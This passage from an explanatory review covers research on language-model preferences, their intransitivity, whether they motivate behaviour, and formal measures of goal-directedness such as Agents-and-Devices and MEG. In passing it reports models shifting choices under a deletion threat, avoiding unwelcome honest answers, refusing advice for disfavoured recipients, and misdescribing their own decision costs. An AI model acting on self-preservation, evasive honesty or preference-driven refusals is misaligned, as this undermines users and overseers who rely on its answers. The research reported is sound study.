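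In another respect, the test is too easy. A program that always answers "A" has a win rate of exactly 0.5 at every step, so its curves never fall and it scores 100%. A real model also passes whenever strengthening the feature does not change its choice. Of the 16 configurations, Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest for curves that never fall and lowest for curves that rise. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' curves less likely to fall but also less likely to rise, so part of the apparent improvement may come from flatter curves.

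Language models also built much of the test. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human reviewers had 35 of them revised, and GPT-5.5 then checked all 146. It tried to recover the intended order of the steps, then judged whether each step changed only the intended feature. On the second check, 9 ladders clearly passed, 22 clearly failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders unless they failed another check, so some may vary more than one feature. The contradiction remains, because the tested models nearly always agreed that the higher step was better, whatever else had changed.

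The paper also reports that models did worst on contested subjects. With reasoning off, they averaged 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. These averages are weak evidence about whole subjects because they come from three and four ladders respectively, and the religion category has only one.

Models respond to the strengthened feature. In about 95% of cases, a ladder's step numbers helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. The models' preferences therefore carry over roughly to new options, but less precisely than a single well-defined ranking would.

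### When noise around one ranking is not enough

A model with a single ranking may still contradict itself if its answers are noisy. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise is a sufficient explanation. They used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

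P(A over C) ≥ max( P(A over B), P(B over C) ).

For example, if the noise is the same for every option, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The gap between A's score and C's is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and a larger gap can't make the model less likely to choose the higher-scoring option.

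Chawla and colleagues asked seven models with public weights to compare jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway self-driving car might kill. Each task had 50 items. They varied the wording, asked about each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when choosing between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

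To see how much inconsistency noise alone would produce, they used each item's average win rate as a stand-in for its score and fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' averages into a probability of choosing one over the other. The curve assumes only that a larger gap never makes the leading item less likely to win. They then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. In nearly every case, the models' real answers broke strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones, even when the wording and order were held fixed. The average shortfall exceeded what noise would produce by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

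The result rules out a single ranking only if the noise is equal for every option, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In Mazeika and colleagues' model, the noise can differ between options. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0, both with little noise, and C scores slightly less than B with a lot of noise. A then beats B almost every time but beats C perhaps 64% of the time, which breaks the condition even though the ranking hasn't changed. But unequal noise can't explain a cycle like the one with the athlete, because in their model the option with the higher average score always wins more than half the time.

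### How consistent rankings add up to a cycle

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several rankings, each consistent, and that different answers come from different ones. The idea comes from the theory of voting. Suppose three voters rank three options:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle although no single voter's do. A model that picked one of these rankings at random for each answer would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

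Mixing even two rankings can violate strong stochastic transitivity. If a model uses the ranking A–B–C for 60% of its answers and B–C–A for the rest, it chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C every time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose A over C every time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

To look for such rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model with up to five of them. The model uses ranking *k* with probability π<sub>k</sub>. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α<sub>k</sub>, and otherwise follows that ranking's scores θ<sub>k</sub>:

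P(*i* over *j*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> [ α<sub>k</sub>/2 + (1 − α<sub>k</sub>) σ(θ<sub>ik</sub> − θ<sub>jk</sub>) ],

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They summarise the weights π as an effective number of rankings. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a split of 90% and 10% counts as about 1.4.

| | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
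|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |

The mixture usually predicted held-out answers at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. But a single ranking was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas but still failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity on them, so failing that test doesn't show that a model has several rankings.

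Human answers to the car dilemmas split into three rankings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, favours children and pregnant women, and is similar to Gemma 4 31B's only ranking (correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, favours law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma's ranking. We would expect several rankings from a crowd of people who disagree, but they are more surprising in a single model. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models acquire them by training on text from millions of authors with incompatible values.

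The factual tasks are a reason for caution, because city populations have one right order and several rankings of them can't reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to persistent confusion about particular cities. OLMo 3 7B needed about twice as many rankings for city populations as for the car dilemmas. The mixture model can therefore show that answers come from several patterns, but not whether those patterns are competing values, mistaken beliefs or correlated noise.

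### From ranking outcomes to working for them

People who care about an outcome will usually work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They fitted utilities to seven models' preferences over policies and over lives saved across countries, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so by the usual standard these preferences were highly coherent.

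Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect extra effort.

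| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won | Combinations of model and task with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Added appeal to do well | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The result for high-ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. A wider gap in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake.

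In a forum discussion of the study *do llms have desires*, one commenter pointed out that it is hard to make human lives depend on an essay and keep the task realistic. The reply was that the models could infer from stronger cues what the researchers wanted. A model might give the sponsor's promise little weight, but the models did not ignore the consequences entirely. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no outcome mentioned.

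A model whose main goal is to satisfy the user would behave much like this. It would respond to an appeal for better work, because the appeal changes what the user wants, but would have little reason to respond to the sponsor's choice of charity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the fitted utilities do not motivate the models' writing, but it is not good evidence that the models have no goals.

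In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a stronger connection for advice. They had five leading models rank 72 potential donation recipients and then, in separate conversations, advise a user on which of two to support. The advice closely matched the models' preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the recipients low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

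This is less impressive than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The link between preferences and behaviour almost disappeared when the models had to answer reading questions to win money for a recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients on those tasks and could have missed a small effect.

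Preferences seem to matter when a model has to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, where models had to carry out the task they picked, they tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and to favour tasks resembling what they write when free to write anything. Such tendencies can affect what a model does without making it work towards any distant outcome.

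In the trade-offs that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, preferences had less influence and consistent patterns were rare. In some cases, a model's choice flipped when a threat, such as deletion, reached a certain level, instead of shifting gradually as the stakes rose.

### Costs that change with the prompt

Medical decisions allow a more exact test, because the right choice depends on both the probability of disease and how bad each mistake would be. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models clinical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a disease. It separately asked them to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

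Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing the disease, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the disease, 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ruling it out, and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60% it should diagnose the disease, and at 2% it should rule it out. Yamin and colleagues reversed this calculation to find the penalties that best explained each model's decisions. They also asked the models to state their penalties.

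| Decisions that match | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the model states | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Costs fitted to its decisions | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |

Random choices among the three options would match any set of costs about a third of the time, so GPT-5 with minimal reasoning described its own decisions worse than chance. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. A simple rule can also produce high agreement. Some models deferred almost every time, and a program that always defers would perfectly match a very low cost of deferring.

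When the researchers added each model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models deferred less and the fitted costs of mistakes changed substantially. The models' decisions also agreed more closely with the newly fitted costs, with agreement rising to between 85% and 100%. A doctor with settled priorities would have no reason to weigh mistakes differently after reading a note of their own estimate. The models decided consistently within each version of the prompt, but their priorities changed between versions.

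The fitted costs still had some predictive value. When Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs, the improvement predicted from the fitted costs correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. Fitted preferences carry over less well to strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences fitted to separate questions did not consistently explain how models played, and that the models favoured their own payoff more than those preferences predicted.

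### One set of goals, several, or none

The models may have one stable set of goals that the experiments measure badly. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a choice between two options mixes real preferences with effects of the method, since a model with no preference must still pick something. Some models scored better on the ladders with reasoning, which fits this explanation. But bad measurement can't easily explain Zhou and Ackerman's result, because their utilities predicted new choices very well and still had no effect on the writing. Fixing the wording and order also didn't remove the inconsistencies that Chawla and colleagues found.

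If a model had several sets of goals, that would explain cycles that survive those controls. Research on models' internal activity offers some support for this explanation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple formula on a model's internal activity to predict how much it favours a task when acting as its usual assistant character. According to the summary published by MATS, a research training programme, the same formula also predicts and steers the choices of other characters, including an evil one with largely opposite preferences. A model may therefore have one mechanism for valuing things but value different things depending on the character it is playing.

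Researchers could follow up by asking a model about A, B and C within one conversation. If the model settles on one ranking per conversation, its cycles should appear only when researchers combine answers from different conversations. The experiment would need care, because a model that can see its earlier answers may just make its later answers consistent with them.

The evidence best supports the view that models' rankings of the outcomes in these studies, such as lives saved abroad or money for a charity, aren't stable goals. The rankings predict answers to similar questions well, but have little or no effect on how well a model performs. Slama and colleagues suggest that the rankings may be associations learned from text that have little effect on behaviour, or that training to be helpful may suppress preferences that could still emerge in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman did not test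 the most advanced models, and neither study looked for long-term plans.

A model's ranking can have consequences even if the model isn't pursuing a goal. If millions of people ask the same few models where to donate, a charity that those models rank low will lose donations.

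## Measuring goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Two groups of researchers have turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They write down a candidate goal, work out how something pursuing it would behave, and compare that with the system's actual behaviour, without asking the system what it prefers. The goal has to predict behaviour better than a mechanical rule in the earlier version, and better than random guessing in the later one.

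### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a record of a system's inputs and outputs and describe the system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". As an agent, it has a goal and usually, but not always, takes the best available step towards it. Let *M*<sub>agt</sub> be the probability of the recorded outputs if the system is an agent, and *M*<sub>dev</sub> their probability if it is a device. If the observer considers both equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

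P(agent | record) = *M*<sub>agt</sub> / (*M*<sub>agt</sub> + *M*<sub>dev</sub>).

The observer doesn't know which goal or which rule is the right one, so each *M* is a weighted average over many candidates:

*M*<sub>agt</sub> = Σ<sub>u</sub> *w*<sub>u</sub> P(record | goal *u*),  *M*<sub>dev</sub> = Σ<sub>d</sub> *w*<sub>d</sub> P(record | device *d*).

The weights are needed because, for any record of behaviour, some rule fits it perfectly. In the general version of the method, a description that takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. A rule that stores all 1,000 moves of the twitching robot predicts every one of them, but its weight is no more than 2<sup>−1000</sup>.

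With this simplicity prior, a stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is an agent, even when it picks its moves with a single neural network and no search. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The thermostat is again a borderline case.

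This prior limits how far the agent explanation can outperform the device explanation. A rule can be any program, including one that contains a planning routine and a goal, so every agent is also a device whose description is only a fixed number of bits longer. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to run. But the method doesn't penalise agents for their planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting twice as many bits for goals. The factor of two is a choice, and borderline cases will depend on it.

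They tested a simpler version in a small maze with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each possible device reacted only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The table gives −ln P for each explanation, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
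| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The path to the blue balloon was almost twice as long as it needed to be, but simple reactions would hardly ever lead there. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then changed course for the green one. No single goal explained this path well, with a score of 92.14 against 64.49 for a device (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation scored 30.30, much better than the device explanation. Allowing such changes would also help explain the behaviour of the surgeon who drops one project for another.

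This method picks the better of two explanations even when both are useless, as the random path shows. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either the rules or the goals scored. Yet the method returns "device" with 92% confidence.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem, because their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses random guessing as the baseline.

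They begin with a causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right. The diagram has three variables: the side the cheese is on (*S*), the direction the mouse takes (*D*), and whether it gets the cheese (*T*). *S* affects *D* because the mouse can tell where the cheese is, and both *S* and *D* affect *T*. The observer treats *D* as a decision and supposes the mouse is maximising a utility *U* that depends on *T*, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

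Knowing that a mouse wants cheese doesn't tell us how good it is at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a whole family of model policies, one for each average utility that the mouse could achieve. Each is the most random policy (the one with the highest entropy) that achieves that average, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. With a single decision, these policies have the form

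π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of action *d* in situation *s*. The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero the model policy is random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably.

The score uses whichever member of the family predicts the real policy π best:

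MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>t</sub> ( ln π<sub>β</sub>(*d*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) − ln(1/*n*<sub>t</sub>) ) ].

Here *n*<sub>t</sub> is the number of actions available at step *t*, so a random guesser would give each action probability 1/*n*<sub>t</sub>. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the situations and actions that the real policy produces.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The model policy goes there with probability e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions under this policy is

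0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 1. Its log-probability is 0, so the score is 0.69 nats.

| Chance of going to the cheese | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
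| MEG (nats) | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Tasks with many steps need a way to value actions that pay off later. MacDermott and colleagues work backwards from the last step, where an action's value *Q* is just its expected utility. For earlier steps,

*Q*<sub>t</sub>(*s*, *d*) = E[ *U*<sub>t</sub> + (1/β) ln Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> exp(β *Q*<sub>t+1</sub>(*s*′, *d*′)) ],

where *s*′ is the next situation. This is roughly what an action is worth if later choices will be as error-prone as β implies. The algorithm is then:

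1. Guess a value for β.
2. Calculate *Q* for every action in every situation, starting from the last step.
3. Build the model policy, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β*Q*).
4. Compare the average utility that the system achieves with the average that the model policy achieves.
5. Raise β if the system does better and lower it if the system does worse, then return to step 2 until the averages match.
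6. Calculate how much better the model policy predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

The mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model policy's average utility is 0 when β is 0 and 0.76 when β is 1, and it matches the mouse's when β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The procedure can't get stuck on a wrong answer, because the difference in step 4 is the slope of predictive accuracy as β changes, and accuracy has only one peak.

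If the goal is unknown, the observer can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a small neural network and adjust it along with β. This search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on that score.

### What the score depends on

Doubling every utility does not change MEG, because halving β then gives the same predictions. MEG should have this property, since the units of utility are arbitrary.

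The highest possible score is the sum of ln *n*<sub>t</sub> over all decisions. That is 0.69 for one choice between two directions, but 13.9 for ten moves in four directions, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Longer tasks can score higher because MEG measures evidence, and they offer more chances to collect it. Each time the 80% mouse chooses, the odds that it is pursuing cheese rather than moving at random rise by a factor of e<sup>0.19</sup>, or about 1.2, on average. The odds take about 24 trials to grow by a factor of 100, compared with seven for the perfect mouse.

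MEG is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. A football fan watching a match on television scores zero for the goal of their team winning, even if they cheer. Nothing the fan does changes the expected result, so the goal predicts their behaviour no better than random guessing.

The mouse's scores are symmetrical because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always goes to it. The maximisation allows negative values of β, which describe a system that minimises the utility. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that neither behaviour is likely to be an accident. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two can make the score negative when the system does worse than random.

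They also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. If someone's work affects whether they can buy a boat only through the money they earn, their score for money is at least as high as their score for the boat. This is because, for any utility function for the boat, we can define the utility of each sum of money as the average boat-utility it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction based on the boat can also be made by considering only money.

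This helps an observer, who can find evidence of a distant goal by looking at the means to it. But MEG can't distinguish an agent that wants something for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

### Two experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points for being in the goal square at the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them. The system loses 10 points for being on a cliff square and 1 point for being on any other square. Thirty per cent of the time, wind carries the system one square further up than its chosen move would.

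In the first experiment, policies moved at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise took the best action. MacDermott and colleagues scored them against the environment's own reward and against the best-fitting utility function the neural network could find.

| Share of random moves | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, environment's reward | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
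| MEG, best-fitting utility | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become random, as they should, but the first row starts surprisingly low. In the second experiment, a policy with no random moves scored 37.8 for the same kind of reward, so making one move in ten at random seems to remove more than nine-tenths of the score. This is probably because the model policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little. A policy that makes some moves at random will sometimes step towards the cliff, which is nearly impossible under a model policy with a high β. Only a low β gives such steps a reasonable probability, and it predicts everything else badly. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' method make mistakes regardless of how much reward they lose, so that method should handle this kind of randomness better.

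Some other utility function also predicted the 10% policy about ten times better than the reward the policy was built to maximise. A high score for the best-fitting goal therefore doesn't show that the system actually has that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point about MEG, which can show that behaviour fits some objective but not that the objective is the agent's own.

The second experiment used policies with no random moves and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

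| Number of goal squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, environment's reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| MEG, best-fitting utility | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell by about half, though not steadily. A simpler example shows why easy goals score lower. Suppose a mouse faces three doors, always takes the first, and finds food there. If that is the only door with food, the goal of getting food predicts the choice with certainty, and the score is ln 3 = 1.10. If the second door also leads to food, the same behaviour is less likely to be deliberate. The goal then predicts each of the two doors with probability 1/2, and the score drops to ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.41.

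The best-fitting score stays high because the neural network can find a narrower goal, such as "food behind the first door". In CliffWorld, the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted them better than the real reward did. (With one goal square, the best-fitting score should be at least 37.8. It is lower because the search doesn't always find the best function.)

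MEG therefore understates how much a system wants anything that is easy to get. Someone who wants to keep dry and is already indoors scores almost zero for that goal, because almost anything they do will keep them dry. Low ability can also lower the score, and correcting for this requires measuring ability separately.

### How the choice of variables decides the result

Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can refer to that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the observer leave the system's own actions out of the goal. The twitching robot gets the maximum score if its utility depends on its twitches, but zero if its utility depends only on things the twitches don't affect.

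Leaving out the actions doesn't help if they can be inferred from the remaining variables. If a robot crosses a room by following a fixed list of moves, every move can be worked out from a complete list of its positions. A utility function that rewards exactly that sequence of positions predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly, so the score is again the maximum. The observer has to choose a less detailed variable, such as the robot's final position.

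A program that always answers "A" is another example. Suppose it answers two-option questions and "A" is right half the time. It scores zero for the goal of answering correctly, because it does no better than chance, but gets the maximum score for the goal of making an "A" appear on the screen. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A more useful target would be something the text brings about, such as whether a user's computer program runs.

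The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that the goal concerns. A mouse that ignores cheese and follows warmth scores near zero if the observer records only cheese. The score also depends on the level of detail, such as whether the observer records what the mouse ate or only that it ate. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

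A system needs little intelligence to get a high score. For example, if the goal is to keep a room at 20 °C and turning the boiler on is the best move whenever the room is colder, a thermostat scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse.

### Access, cost and changed circumstances

A recording of behaviour isn't enough to calculate MEG, because the observer must be able to run the model policies in the system's environment to learn how well they would do. This is easy in a simulated grid, but much harder for a company or an AI system that deals with the public.

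The calculation requires more computation as the number of situations and actions grows. MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on a grid of 40 squares and warn that it may be impossible to carry out in full for large problems.

The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two mice might behave identically everywhere except in the entrance hall, where one enters a maze with cheese and the other enters an empty cellar. The first may get a high score for the goal of getting cheese and the second a score near zero, although they differ only in that one choice.

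A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar conditions may predict it badly in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even an observer who knows an agent's goal sometimes can't tell what the agent will do when circumstances change. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It knows that the first succeeds 40% of the time for ordinary patients and the second 60%, so it prefers the second. Then some patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

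Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs the AI could hold about how the treatments work. Both fit everything observed in ordinary patients. Under one, the second treatment would still be better for patients on the drug, by 80% to 20%, but under the other, the first would be better, by 80% to 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which set it believes. Bellot and colleagues also derive a formula for cases where past behaviour does rule out some decisions. Such cases are more likely if the new condition was already common in the old data.

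MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work calculate MEG while the experimenter changes the environment, because a real goal should keep predicting behaviour after the change.

### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They support this with five variations on the mouse example.

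In the first example, there is no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues' definition gives a score of zero here. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true in the sense that none of them gives any evidence of the goal. The example is more troubling if the mouse is methodically searching the grid for cheese that isn't there. The mouse may well have the goal, but MEG for getting cheese can't detect it. To detect it, an experimenter would have to put cheese in the grid on some trials.

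The second example replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. A stone can do only one thing, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its score can't be above zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about causal influence may already cover this case.

In the third example, the cheese is a black hole, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the result depends on how one formalises the situation, since the mouse's choices lead to different intermediate states. If an observer draws an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate, the theorem as stated does not apply, but the definition still gives zero, because every policy has the same expected utility and the only model policy is the random one. The score can be positive only if the observer switches to another goal, such as reaching the black hole from the left.

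The fourth objection, which is much harder to answer, is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. If cheese is the only food in every trial, "cheese" and "food" get identical scores. An experimenter can separate them by putting bread on one side and cheese on the other. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, "cheese" scores 0.69 and "food" scores zero, because both sides have food. That still leaves open whether the mouse wants cheddar or cheese in general, and no finite set of trials will settle every such question. Scientists face the same problem whenever they choose between theories that agree on all the data so far. In practice, they test the distinctions that matter. Someone deciding where to leave a sandwich needs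 to know whether the mouse eats bread, but not whether it prefers a particular brand of cheddar.

In the last example, two mice watch each other and choose at the same moment. Each mouse's decision affects the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's kind of causal model doesn't allow. Part of the problem comes from how Rajcic and Søgaard set up the example. If each mouse instead reacts to what the other did a moment earlier, the arrows run forwards in time and there is no loop. An observer can also measure one mouse while treating the other as part of its environment, though the result then applies only to its behaviour with that companion. Strategic reasoning is still a problem. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the standard ways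 of solving such games become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a framework for studying when a group behaves like a single agent with its own goal. They use causal games, in which one player's rule for acting can depend on the other players' rules, and look for combinations of rules that are stable together. Anything counts as an agent if its utility is the same whatever happens, so they also define a "non-trivial" agent, whose behaviour must change in at least some circumstances.

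They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one utility function. Under VCG voting, a system designed to make honest voting the best strategy, the prediction error was 95% smaller than if they had assumed pollution wouldn't change. When the median vote decided, the error was 89% smaller. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating the country as an agent gave predictions about 9% worse than assuming no change. The simulation was a proof of concept, and large games still take a lot of computation to solve. It does show that interaction between agents doesn't rule out measuring goals by prediction, and that the method can find that a group isn't well described as a single agent.

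The remaining disagreement is about whether such measurements are objective. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a version of the triviality argument that covers beliefs as well as goals, and shows that a system usually fits more than one description. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. The observer has to choose the system's boundary, which variables to include, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

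Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that every measure of goal-directedness depends on such choices. As with the earlier methods for avoiding triviality, this doesn't make the result arbitrary, because two people who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the environment will get the same MEG for the same mouse. But Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

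In practice, the two sides disagree little. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for features such as persistence. This would avoid specifying a goal in advance, but someone would still have to decide what counts as persistence.

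### Looking inside the system

MEG compares actions with the real environment, so a mouse that runs the wrong way because it is mistaken about the cheese's location gets the same score as a mouse that is avoiding the cheese. If researchers could read a system's beliefs from its internal activity, they could judge its actions by those beliefs instead.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to do this. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grids of different sizes towards a goal square. They trained a small neural network to decode a map of the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The network classified each square as a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position, and was right about 70 to 75% of the time. The decoded positions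 of the goal and the model were on average less than two squares off.

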